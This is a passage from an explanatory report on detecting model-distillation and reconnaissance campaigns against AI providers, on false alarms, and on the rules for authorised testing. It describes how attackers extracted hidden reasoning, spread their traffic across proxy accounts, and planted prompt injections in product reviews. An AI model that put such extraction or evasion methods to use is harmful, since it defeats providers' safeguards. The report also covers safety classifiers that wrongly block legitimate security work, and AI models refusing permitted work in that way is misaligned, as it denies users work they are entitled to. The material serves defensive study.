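| Payment details | Somebody has to pay for the accounts | Colleagues with a company card, families, a reseller's customers |
| Network address | The requests may come from one machine or building | Offices, universities, mobile networks, users of the same privacy service |
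| Timing | One program may be dividing its work among the accounts | Companies whose scheduled jobs all start on the hour, students with the same deadline |
| Request metadata | The accounts may run the same software with the same settings | Everyone who installed that software and left the settings alone |
| Prompt structure | The prompts may come from one template | Users of the same application, or readers of the same tutorial |

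Rare matches are better evidence than common ones, but a large provider has so many accounts that even rare matches happen by chance. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. If a trait matches by accident in one pair in a million, it will link about 500,000 pairs of unrelated accounts. Requiring a second, equally rare and independent match would cut the expected number of false pairs from 500,000 to about 0.5.

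Matches between accounts are often not independent. Two colleagues may share an office address, a company card, working hours and a prompt template because they work for the same firm. A program that treats these as four independent matches will wrongly calculate a probability close to 1 that one person controls both accounts.

Groups can also grow by accident. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, all three are grouped even though A and C have nothing in common. One university's address could link thousands of students this way. A defender can ignore any address or card that very many accounts share, but will then miss a network that uses such an address.

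Defenders may be most tempted to link accounts by prompt structure, because they can read it. Anthropic's approximation of a prompt it saw repeatedly begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge". One such prompt is unremarkable, but Anthropic treated it as a sign of distillation when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

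Repeated prompts across accounts do not by themselves show coordination, because they have a common innocent cause. Many applications ask customers to supply their own API key for the model. If a data-analysis program with a built-in prompt had five thousand customers, the provider would receive the same instructions from five thousand unrelated accounts. The provider would need a second link, such as shared payment details, before treating those accounts as a group.

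### What gave three campaigns away

The February disclosure says something about how Anthropic linked each campaign.

The DeepSeek campaign was the smallest, with over 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic thinks the operators were load balancing, or spreading the work so that no single account carried too much of it. Anthropic used request metadata to trace the campaign to specific researchers at the lab.

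Moonshot's campaign had over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, using hundreds of accounts of different types and several access routes. Anthropic says this variety made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff exposed it.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, about four fifths of the total. Anthropic attributed them through metadata and what it calls infrastructure indicators, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

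Payment details and timing can show that accounts are coordinated, but not who runs them. To identify the operators, Anthropic relied on metadata in all three cases, but it describes this evidence in the least detail. It doesn't say which fields it used or how it matched requests to somebody's public profile. The match may have come from file paths that coding tools sent along with the code, since these often contain the user's name. Names can be faked, although it is hard to see why anyone would do so across millions of requests.

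The timing evidence against MiniMax is weaker on its own because many honest customers also switch to a new model on the day it comes out.

### Proxy networks and the people behind them

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so labs there use proxy services that resell access through many accounts opened under false pretences. In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

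A defender may correctly link accounts like these to one reseller but wrongly conclude that a single customer is behind them. The reseller's customers may include both a lab copying the model and a student who wants help with an essay. In September Anthropic described a single account that had relayed tens of thousands of messages within days for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Labs also share these networks. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, and some of the accounts it used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing all the traffic on those accounts to Alibaba would have overstated its activity.

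The Moonshot traffic in the table is even harder to recognise from its content. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers wrote those prompts for their own needs, so there was no reason to expect them to share a template.

Some copiers use transcripts of other people's conversations with a model, so they have no accounts for the provider to link. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that log their users' exchanges. Anthropic's records would show the original users but not the buyer.

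### A trial run

One episode in the September disclosure fits the definition of reconnaissance. Providers usually hide or summarise a model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, because that text is especially valuable for training a copy. An unnamed lab sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the lab then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

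The lab was probing to plan something bigger, and a provider that linked the trial requests in time would have had a warning. Anthropic doesn't say whether it linked them in time, or how many accounts the lab used for the trial.

OpenAI's case may also have included a trial, although OpenAI hasn't said so. Johnson reports that low-level activity began on 1 July and rose gradually to a peak on 24 and 25 July, so some of the earlier activity could have been testing.

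Most reconnaissance is far smaller than the campaigns, so they are a poor guide to how well linking would work against it. Timing and prompt structure become useful when they repeat. If someone splits LLMmap's eight questions among eight accounts, each account sends a different question, and the timing doesn't distinguish them from other users. A known question might still match a signature. Otherwise the operator has only the account details, such as payment and address. An open model server has no accounts, so its operator has only addresses and connection fingerprints.

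### Bans and falling totals

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes the July operation as an attempt to extract protected reasoning. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing the reasoning where they could see it, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. By 28 July OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users, and it says it "fully disrupted" the operation that day. It banned accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and fixed the bug the operators had exploited.

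OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether all the activity was related. A set of 15,000 users who match the same pattern may not be one group, because a technique that works tends to spread.

Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. Just Security notes that after Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Anthropic therefore tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), which covers a report OpenAI published in November, says that OpenAI also bans whole networks, totalling thousands or tens of thousands of accounts a week. These totals reflect how much work the companies are doing, but not how much copying they prevent, because an operator who replaces every banned account adds to the count each time.

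Anthropic has published one figure that is closer to a result. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports "early evidence" suggesting that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". This is the same range, and it shows that the fall is in stolen reasoning, not in all the answers collected.

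Account linking probably explains only part of the improvement. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* describes three layers of defence. Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing the earlier context of a conversation, which had been a common way to extract the model's reasoning. It added a classifier that blocks extraction attempts. It also set tighter limits on accounts that keep trying and began charging for blocked requests. The first two layers can work without linking accounts. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after their attack began, but it hasn't separated the effect of the bans from that of the other measures.

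A 99% fall in stolen reasoning doesn't make a copied model 99% worse. In Anthropic's own tests, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

OpenAI's latest figures also measure how often extraction succeeds, not how well activity can be linked across accounts or providers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), attempts to extract reasoning in the company's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

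### Warning signs in the joint advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published advice for AI companies, titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse six firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They recommend watching for three patterns of use.

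- **Usage out of proportion to the subscription.** The agencies say the firms bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. A flat monthly fee is good value when twenty people use the account, and the account then shows far more activity than one person would produce. So does the account of one enthusiast who leaves an agent running overnight.
- **New accounts at maximum use at once.** Most new customers try a few requests first. An account that replaces a banned one can start at full speed, because the program behind it is already running. A company that moves a finished application from another provider will do the same.
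- **Enterprise-scale throughput.** This means a volume of requests that would normally come from a large organisation. It is most telling on an account that claims to be something smaller. A university group that runs a benchmark over a weekend can also reach it.

eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) makes the general point that heavy use by businesses can produce some of the same signals, so volume alone doesn't establish malice. Its advice is to compare account, payment, network and request records with one another.

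A provider of any size can easily measure all three patterns without reading prompts, so they are a sensible first check. But each depends on at least one account being unusually busy. They might well have picked out Alibaba's accounts at their peak, though they would have missed typical users in OpenAI's July case, who sent two prompts a day. They would also miss almost any reconnaissance. The patterns would be more useful if applied to linked groups of accounts. For example, a provider could check whether forty new accounts with one payment method all started at full speed on the same morning.

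### Sharing data between providers

Linking within one company fails when the activity is spread across several. The agencies say the accused firms deliberately divided their work among providers, cloud platforms and aggregators (services that offer many companies' models through one interface), and that their software automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one. Some aggregators also remove details of the user. Each company then sees only part of the activity, which may look harmless. The agencies therefore recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare what they see.

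Zhipu's campaign before the release of its GLM 5.3 model is a good example of how sharing records between providers could help. According to Anthropic, Zhipu collected solutions to computer-security puzzles mainly from another American lab's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Anthropic's records would contain the grading and the other lab's would contain the solutions, so someone with both could see the whole pipeline.

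Providers already share some information. In February Anthropic said that industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped it attribute some of the campaigns. OpenAI shared information about the July operation with groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers. In an April memo quoted by ASIS International, the White House alleged that campaigns were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". PC Gamer reported that the administration planned to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate.

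The first difficulty is privacy, because the most useful links are personal data such as names, card details, addresses and phone numbers. A company can share a hash of a phone number instead of the number itself, but this is weak protection because a computer can hash every possible phone number and look for the match. Sharing prompts poses a greater privacy risk. The traffic that Chinese labs relayed to Claude contained names, email addresses and company documents belonging to hundreds of people who did not know that Anthropic would receive them. If Anthropic passed such prompts to other providers as evidence, it would spread the data further.

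Sharing links between companies also spreads mistakes. A customer wrongly linked to activity at one company loses an account there, but if that company sends the link to its competitors and they act on it, the customer may lose access to every leading model at once, with no obvious place to appeal.

The other difficulty is competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell each other about customers and whether they may agree to refuse to serve one. The Slop News reports, citing people familiar with the discussions, that AI companies are unsure what they can share under existing antitrust guidance and want clearer direction from the US government. The worry is reasonable because the customers in question are often building competing models. An honest start-up could come under suspicion for the same reason as a dishonest one, and the companies that exclude it would all benefit.

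Providers could avoid much of this by sharing facts about methods and infrastructure but not about people. The fixed wording of a prompt template or the address range of a known proxy service usually doesn't identify an individual customer. Each provider could search its own records for these and judge any matches for itself. This would still have helped with Alibaba, whose software added the same instruction to every request. It would help less against an operator who uses different infrastructure and wording with each provider.

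### What outsiders can check

China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called the White House's claims in April "pure slander", and the day after the joint advisory its Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds. The ministry also argued that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The American companies agree with this, and Anthropic says it distils its own models. They object to the false accounts and the lack of permission, which the ministry's argument doesn't cover.

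The dispute over the facts is harder to settle from outside, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish totals and descriptions of what they found but not the underlying records, the rules they used to link accounts or the error rates of those rules. The false positive rate of below 0.1% that Anthropic reports is for the classifier that blocks individual requests. It doesn't measure how often Anthropic puts an innocent account in a hostile group. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for its attribution to Moonshot and declined to give more information "for security reasons".

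That reason has some merit, because an operator who knew exactly which traits gave the accounts away would change them. But it doesn't fully explain what Anthropic left out. In the same September publication, Anthropic lists internet domains and a network address connected with a fraudulent dating-app business, which other companies can look up in their own logs, but it gives no such list for the distillation campaigns.

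Outsiders have to estimate token counts from the disclosed totals. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for two of the labs in the February disclosure. It assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange because Anthropic gave no figure, and it warns that quantity is a crude measure of how much the copying model gains.

Readers can also check the advisory's claims against public dates, and one does not match. According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only at the end of September 2025. This may just be careless drafting, but it is a reason not to treat the agencies' details as independently verified.

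Google has also reported a campaign, with over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Reports from several companies are weaker corroboration than they seem, because the companies exchange information with one another and with the government, and their findings are not fully separate. The companies also compete with the accused labs, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. However, Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away, and a company has little reason to make up paying customers and say it banned them.

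Large-scale copying through false accounts seems very likely to have taken place, because the descriptions are specific and many of them agree. The exact totals, and which lab was behind each exchange, are less certain. The companies could give stronger evidence without revealing their methods. Staff could open groups of accounts under common control, recruit volunteers who share an office but work independently, and measure how often the linking system gets each kind wrong. An outside auditor could examine a random sample of banned groups under a confidentiality agreement. The companies could also publish how many banned accounts were later restored on appeal, which would give customers some indication of how often bans are mistaken.

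## What an alert does and does not prove

Without error rates, outsiders can't tell how many of the accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI banned were hostile. A defender reading an alert from their own system has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the online shop's gateway raises an alert because one key has asked for the model's name, its tools and its system prompt within two minutes. The staff know only that these requests were made with that key, so they would be going too far if they said that hackers had scouted the chatbot.

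### From a log entry to an enemy

The staff have treated four separate claims as one: that the gateway recorded the requests, that a rule flagged them, that they were reconnaissance, and that the sender was hostile. Each claim after the first needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

Before the staff rely on the record, they need to know that the clock was right, that two entries aren't the start and end of one streamed answer, and that the address belongs to the visitor rather than a proxy. A matching entry in the web server's log would settle most of this.

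A flag shows only that requests matched a rule. To interpret it, staff need the rule's version, its threshold and the text that triggered it, and they should get the same result when they run the requests through the rule again. Even when the rule works as designed, the flag may give no information about the sender. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the response usually includes a category such as "cyber". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* defines this as a request that could enable cyber harm, so the category describes what someone could do with the answer, regardless of who asked. The document adds that benign security work can also trigger it.

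Calling activity reconnaissance is a claim about the sender's purpose, and the best evidence of purpose is often what the sender did next. If someone learns that a shop's chatbot can look up orders and then asks for other customers' orders, their earlier questions were fairly clearly reconnaissance. If they ask about a jacket instead, they were probably just curious. It also helps to know whether the API key belongs to a developer who was working at the time.

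Real reconnaissance may come from testers the shop has hired. The quickest check is to ask whoever commissions tests. If nobody commissioned one, the staff need evidence that the sender was hostile, such as proof that the key was stolen or a later break-in from the same source. Some senders will turn out to be researchers who had no permission but meant no harm. GreyNoise reported two campaigns and attributed the more aggressive one to such researchers, on thin evidence. Anthropic, by contrast, had several kinds of evidence when it attributed a campaign to MiniMax.

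Until the shop has something comparable, the accurate entry for its incident log is that one key triggered the three-question rule at 03:10.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detector that tests very well can still be wrong in nearly every alarm if very little of the traffic is hostile. The share of traffic that is hostile is the base rate, and people tend to ignore it when they judge evidence. Axelsson (2000) applied this to intrusion detection in ordinary computer networks, starting from a medical example that Beznosov (2012) reproduces in the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*. In the example, a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people with a wrong result far outnumber the sick.

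For an AI service, let $H$ mean that a query window is hostile and $A$ that the detector raises an alarm. The chance that an alarm is right is then

$$P(H\mid A)=\frac{P(H)\,P(A\mid H)}{P(H)\,P(A\mid H)+P(\text{not }H)\,P(A\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the base rate, $P(A\mid H)$ the true positive rate and $P(A\mid \text{not }H)$ the false positive rate.

Suppose a large provider judges 100,000 windows a day, of which 10 are hostile, using the MMD detector of Liu and colleagues. That detector caught 93.7% of windows that were a tenth hostile and flagged 0.3% of harmless ones. The table also gives the results for two lower false positive rates.

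| False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 9 | 300 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 48% |

The 10 hostile windows a day are an assumption, because no provider has published the real number. At the 0.3% rate, about 24% of alarms would be right if there were 100 hostile windows a day, and 0.3% of alarms would be right if there were one.

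Catching more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. If a detector caught all 10 hostile windows and still flagged 0.3% of harmless ones, that share would rise from 3.0% to 3.2%. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by "its ability to suppress false alarms". He assumed a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion and flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be wrong. He worried that staff would learn to ignore every alarm, even on days when they had time to check them all.

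False positives are less of a problem for a small service. If it fills one window a day, a 0.3% false positive rate produces about one false alarm a year. Given the same base rate, each alarm is no more likely to be real than one of the large provider's, but there are few enough for someone to investigate each one properly.

The difference between 3% and 48% depends entirely on lowering the false positive rate to 0.01%, and Liu and colleagues' test is far too small to show that a detector has done so. They judged 50 harmless windows for each of their 14 pairings, and repeated this three times, for a total of 2,100 windows. A 0.3% false positive rate in that sample is about six false alarms, which is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 0.1% to 0.6%.

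A perfect score on the 2,100 windows would not have shown that the false-alarm rate was as low as 0.01% either. A detector with that rate has an 81% chance of raising no false alarms in 2,100 windows, but one with a rate ten times higher still has a 12% chance. As a rule of thumb, after $n$ tests without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below $3/n$, which is 0.14% for 2,100 windows. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 30,000 harmless windows, or 45 million queries, without a false alarm.

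The test also used less data than 50 separate windows would provide. Filling 50 windows of 1,500 queries without repeats would take 75,000 queries, more than some of the datasets contain, so in those datasets the windows must have shared many queries. Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold from 1,000 comparisons of harmless batches, which is too few to estimate a value that only one comparison in 10,000 exceeds.

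The large provider in the example could measure its false positive rate much better on its own traffic, since it gets 30,000 windows in about seven hours. About three of those would be hostile, so staff would have to investigate each alarm before counting it as false. Outsiders can't run this check, so they should treat any claim of a very low false positive rate as unproven unless it includes the number of windows tested.

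### Harmless visitors who look like probers

Some people send a service exactly what a prober would, as part of their ordinary work.

| Activity | What reaches the service | What would help to identify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uptime monitor | The same short greeting at fixed intervals, day and night | A key that the owner issued for monitoring |
| Software tests | Empty prompts, wrong keys and requests for models that don't exist | Bursts that follow changes to the developers' code |
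| Benchmark run | Thousands of questions on many subjects | Questions from a published test set |
| Model comparison site | A catalogue read, then one prompt to every model | A named operator who publishes the results |
| Academic audit | Questions about the model's identity, or one tiny request repeated for weeks | A contact address in the User-Agent, or a reply from the university |

A monitor that sends "hi" once a minute would send 2,880 greetings in two days, more than the 2,619 that one visitor sent to each model on Zenity Labs' decoy. Requests for nonexistent models are one of the better signatures of reconnaissance, but developers also make them deliberately to test how their program handles the error. Benchmark runs are particularly hard for MMD to distinguish from reconnaissance, because a broad set of exam questions looks nothing like a service's normal traffic.

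A prober can imitate the requests that monitors and tests send, so an owner who exempts monitoring from alerts should exempt a particular API key rather than every request that says "hi". That works for the owner's own programs, but a provider has no list of its customers' monitors and tests, and usually has to ask the customer.

Innocent people can also trigger detectors built for a specific attack. Many developers tell a model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers, hoping to improve the answer or make errors easier to find. According to Anthropic's documentation, such a field can make its classifier treat the request as an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning. The instruction may be in a tool description that the user has never seen. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026) collects complaints from programmers whom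 Anthropic's cyber safeguards stopped while they were installing software on small devices, running routine system audits or hardening their own programs. Some found that every later message failed too, presumably because each new message is sent with the conversation so far. These complaints don't show how common the problem is.

### What a wrongful flag costs

On 24 September 2026 Anthropic resumed charging for some requests that its safeguards block, to make repeated extraction attempts expensive. 许, reporting on the company's October account of its defences, writes that the charges apply only where the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. Anthropic's documentation confirms the charges but not the number, mentioning only "low volumes of false positives". The charges cover requests blocked for biology, help with building competing models, and extraction of reasoning. A customer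 whose harmless request is blocked in one of these categories gets an empty response and pays the normal price for the input. Anthropic doesn't charge for cyber blocks that come before any output, which suggests that its cyber classifier has not reached the same standard.

An average below 0.1% can also hide a heavy burden on a few customers. If an application's system prompt asks for a "reasoning" field, the classifier might block every request the application makes, and the developer would pay for all of them until someone changed the prompt. According to 许, Anthropic acknowledges that requests are occasionally blocked by mistake and that the charges affect legitimate users.

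On 23 October 2026 OpenAI deactivated the account of a security researcher known as @log4j, which held about $500 of credit, for "cyber abuse". The researcher had used OpenAI's service to analyse the software of their own Samsung television, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). Eleven days later OpenAI restored the account and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first reports of bans among users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to 12 October, and quotes an OpenAI engineer who called the blocks "mostly accidental". Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reported refusals but no bans.

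These cases show what an innocent person can lose when an alert is wrong, but not how often reconnaissance alerts are wrong, because OpenAI was looking for misuse. @log4j was already well known and the ban caused a public argument, which may have helped, but most customers don't have that kind of audience.

Anthropic publishes appeal figures for all its bans combined, not separately for distillation or reconnaissance. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). Banned users made 398,000 appeals, and the company overturned 42,000 bans, which is 11% of appeals but 0.4% of bans. If the users who never appealed were all rightly banned, about 0.4% of bans were wrong. If they were innocent as often as those who did appeal, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is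 probably nearer the low end, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. They also can't be used to calculate a false positive rate, which would require the number of harmless accounts that Anthropic left alone.

Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that security researchers were moving from locked-down American models to open ones, some of them Chinese. A researcher who runs a model at home no longer triggers a provider's alerts, but probably also stops reporting faults to that provider.

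### Whether to act on a weak signal

Defenders often argue that they should respond to an alert even when it is probably wrong. They reason that reconnaissance comes before attacks, that an early response can prevent an attack, and that a successful attack does far more damage than an unnecessary response.

Many attacks begin with reconnaissance, but treating an alert as a warning of attack assumes that a fair share of probing leads to one. There is no good public figure for that share. Honeypots mostly record visitors who send two or three requests and never return.

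The claim about damage is much stronger for break-ins than for copying. Sysdig could estimate the daily cost of a stolen cloud account, but nobody can say with confidence what a few thousand copied answers are worth. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they lock in restrictions, and a provider could ask the same before tightening its own rules. Needless responses also do cumulative damage. UT Austin's lecture *Intrusion Detection* accepts that a missed attack may be severe but warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore the system. A defender who responds to every alert may therefore miss a real attack.

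Whether an alert helps prevent an attack depends on how the defender responds. Blocking an address delays a prober only for the few minutes it takes to get another. Replacing a default key or closing an open server removes the weakness no matter who sent the probe, so it is worth doing even if the alert was false.

The argument can be written as a rule. Let $p$ be the chance that the alert comes from someone who will attack, $q$ the chance that the response prevents the attack, $L$ the loss from the attack, and $C$ the harm of responding to a harmless customer. Responding is worthwhile when

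$$p\,q\,L>(1-p)\,C$$

With $p$ at 3% and $q$ at 50%, the loss has to be about 65 times the harm to justify the response. If the response prevents only one attack in ten, the loss has to be more than 300 times the harm. Keeping a log for another month does so little harm that it easily meets this test, but banning a business customer whose own product runs on the model usually will not. The argument therefore supports responses that do little harm and that the defender can undo, but it is a poor justification for bans.

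### Watching, slowing, asking and blocking

A defender can match the response to the strength of the evidence, and move to a harsher one only when more evidence arrives.

| Response | Cost to a harmless customer | Effect on someone with eight questions | Effect on someone copying the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch | Some loss of privacy | None, but the record survives | None until staff act |
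| Slow down | Delays, mostly for heavy users | Almost none | Copying takes longer or needs more accounts |
| Ask for identification | Time and anonymity | Many would probably leave | Each account needs a believable identity |
| Block | Loss of the service | A new address or account | Replacement accounts |

Watching includes sending flagged traffic to a closer check. Anthropic does this with its classifiers for harmful content. One that uses less compute screens every exchange, and a more accurate one examines only the exchanges that the first one flags. The first classifier can have more false positives because its flag alone never leads to a refusal. In the earlier example, spending five minutes of staff time on each of the 309 daily alarms would take nearly 26 hours a day. If a closer automatic check cleared 97% of the false alarms and kept all the true ones, about 18 alarms would remain,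 and half of them would be correct.

The closer check that follows an alert has to use different evidence to rule out a false alarm. A second program that reads the same text will probably also flag a translator who has spent a week on legal contracts, but checking the account's payment history might clear them.

Rate-limiting an account works against campaigns to copy a model, because they need many answers. But someone who needs only eight questions to fingerprint a model can still finish in eight minutes at one request a minute.

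Asking for identification suits customers whose work looks hostile but isn't. Anthropic has three access tiers for approved security work. Individual subscribers can get only the Defense tier, while the other two are for organisations and have default caps of 75 and 25 approved users. Anthropic says its classifiers may still block work that a tier allows. Asking for identification also puts off people with good reasons to stay anonymous, including auditors who suspect the provider of swapping models and want the same treatment as any other customer.

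A provider can also give a flagged customer a weaker model without telling them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was changing course after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests made to its most capable model. According to its current documentation, Anthropic offers customers a fallback model for many blocked requests, and the response names the model that answered. A hidden downgrade reveals less about the filter to a prober. But when most flagged people are innocent, most of those misled will be innocent too, and a researcher running a benchmark would publish results for the wrong model.

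Blocking is right when the evidence makes a harmless explanation unlikely, as when someone logs in with a default key and then reads the gateway's master key from memory. The decision is easiest when a key is stolen, because its rightful owner also wants it blocked. Bans based on weaker evidence will sometimes be mistaken, so a provider that issues them needs staff who can read an appeal and restore the account and its credit in less than eleven days.

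## The footprint of an authorised test and how testers reduce it

A tester working for the online shop can trigger any of these responses, including the loss of the account that the shop's customers depend on. Permission doesn't change what the requests look like or what they do. Careful testers therefore limit their footprint, which includes requests, alerts, costs, changed data and effects on other people.

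A test can be large in one part of its footprint and tiny in another. The table compares two imaginary tests of the shop's chatbot. In the first, the tester sends 20,000 questions to a staging copy, a duplicate of the service that no customer uses. In the second, the tester sends the live chatbot a single message that gets it to cancel an order, which turns out to be a real customer's.

| Part of the footprint | 20,000 questions to a staging copy | One message to the live chatbot |
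| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 20,000 | 1 |
| Requests flagged | Perhaps several hundred | Probably none |
| Cost and load | About 24 million input tokens, over five and a half hours at one question a second | Two model calls |
| Data changed or exposed | Invented orders | A real order |
| Tools triggered | Dummy versions | The order system and the courier's booking system |
| Effects on third parties | Some load on the model provider | A customer without a parcel and a courier with a cancelled job |
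| Records left afterwards | Logs at the shop and the provider | The same kinds of log, a cancelled order and an email to the customer |

The first test sends 20,000 times as many requests as the second, but most testers would much rather explain the first to the shop's owner. The flagged requests still matter because somebody has to read the alerts. If the tester used the same key as the live chatbot, the provider might also slow down or suspend the shop's real traffic.

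A small footprint is different from a hidden one. If the shop's staff know the tester's name, key and working hours, and the tester asks 40 questions about invented orders, the test is visible but leaves almost nothing behind. A test that nobody notices may still have copied customer records. Making a test harder to see doesn't keep customers' orders from disappearing, and it takes away the staff's chance to intervene. Some authorised tests deliberately don't tell the defending staff, which makes the tests less thorough, but the people in charge of the systems still know about them.

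### Who has to agree

The shop can let a tester attack what it owns, such as its application, its order records and its instructions to the model. But it rents the model and perhaps the server, and the courier owns the booking system behind one of the chatbot's tools. The shop can't waive the rules of the model provider, the server host or the courier by signing an authorisation.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers the end users of products built on Claude, including products that reach Claude through a cloud platform. It therefore applies to a tester who only types into the shop's chat window and has never signed anything with Anthropic. The policy permits security testing with the system owner's authorisation. It requires Anthropic's prior authorisation for attempts to get around the guardrails in Anthropic's own products. Its examples of such attempts are jailbreaking (talking a model out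 of its restrictions) and prompt injection (slipping it instructions that it should not follow).

The shop can authorise a test of whether the chatbot will show one customer another's order, because that mainly tests the shop's access controls. Testing whether Claude will write malware clearly concerns Anthropic's safeguards. The case is less clear when a tester plants an instruction in a product review to see whether the chatbot obeys it, because this tests the shop's application by a method that Anthropic lists by name. It is sensible to ask Anthropic in writing before starting such a test.

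Microsoft publishes one set of rules of engagement for testing nearly all its online services, including its AI services, and AWS has a policy for tests on a customer's own account.

| | Anthropic | Microsoft | AWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests of the customer's own application | Allowed with the owner's authorisation | Azure needs no advance approval | No advance approval for services on a permitted list |
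| Attempts to bypass a model's restrictions | Prior authorisation from Anthropic | Encouraged within the customer's own assets | The model provider's terms also apply |
| Heavy traffic | Barred when researchers test Anthropic's own systems for security flaws | No automated testing that generates "excessive traffic" | Stress tests above set limits need permission |
| Tests of the platform itself | Under a separate disclosure policy | Limited to a first proof that a flaw exists | Not allowed for AWS's own services |

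These rules can conflict when one company hosts another's model. Microsoft encourages customers to try to bypass system prompts, and it sells access to Claude through Foundry. A tester who tries to bypass a Claude model's system prompt on Foundry may be within Microsoft's rules but lack the authorisation Anthropic requires. Software on Amazon's Bedrock may look for breaches of both AWS's terms and the model provider's, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

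Even with Microsoft's permission, an outside firm that tests an Azure application needs explicit written authorisation from the application's owner. Microsoft tells both sides to put this in their service agreement before testing begins. On AWS, a tester has to check each service against the permitted list. For example, AWS doesn't support customer penetration tests of its contact-centre service, Connect Customer, so if the shop's chatbot hands difficult conversations to that service, the test has to stop at the handover.

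Tools add more owners to the list. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports about agents that connect to outside tools through MCP, a common standard for connecting them, but requires testers to follow the terms of the firms that run those tools. The shop's tester needs to either get the courier's consent before sending anything to its real booking system or use a dummy that imitates it.

### Bug bounties and verified access

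A bug bounty gives outsiders advance permission to look for faults, but only the kinds it lists. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers agents that hostile text can hijack and ways around account restrictions, among other things. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for certain kinds of jailbreak.

One of OpenAI's conditions limits how far testers can reduce their footprint. A hijacking has to work at least half the time, so a single success isn't enough to report. Even five successes in ten tries are weak evidence, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Showing that a borderline fault qualifies takes many more attempts, so it is even more important that each one does no harm.

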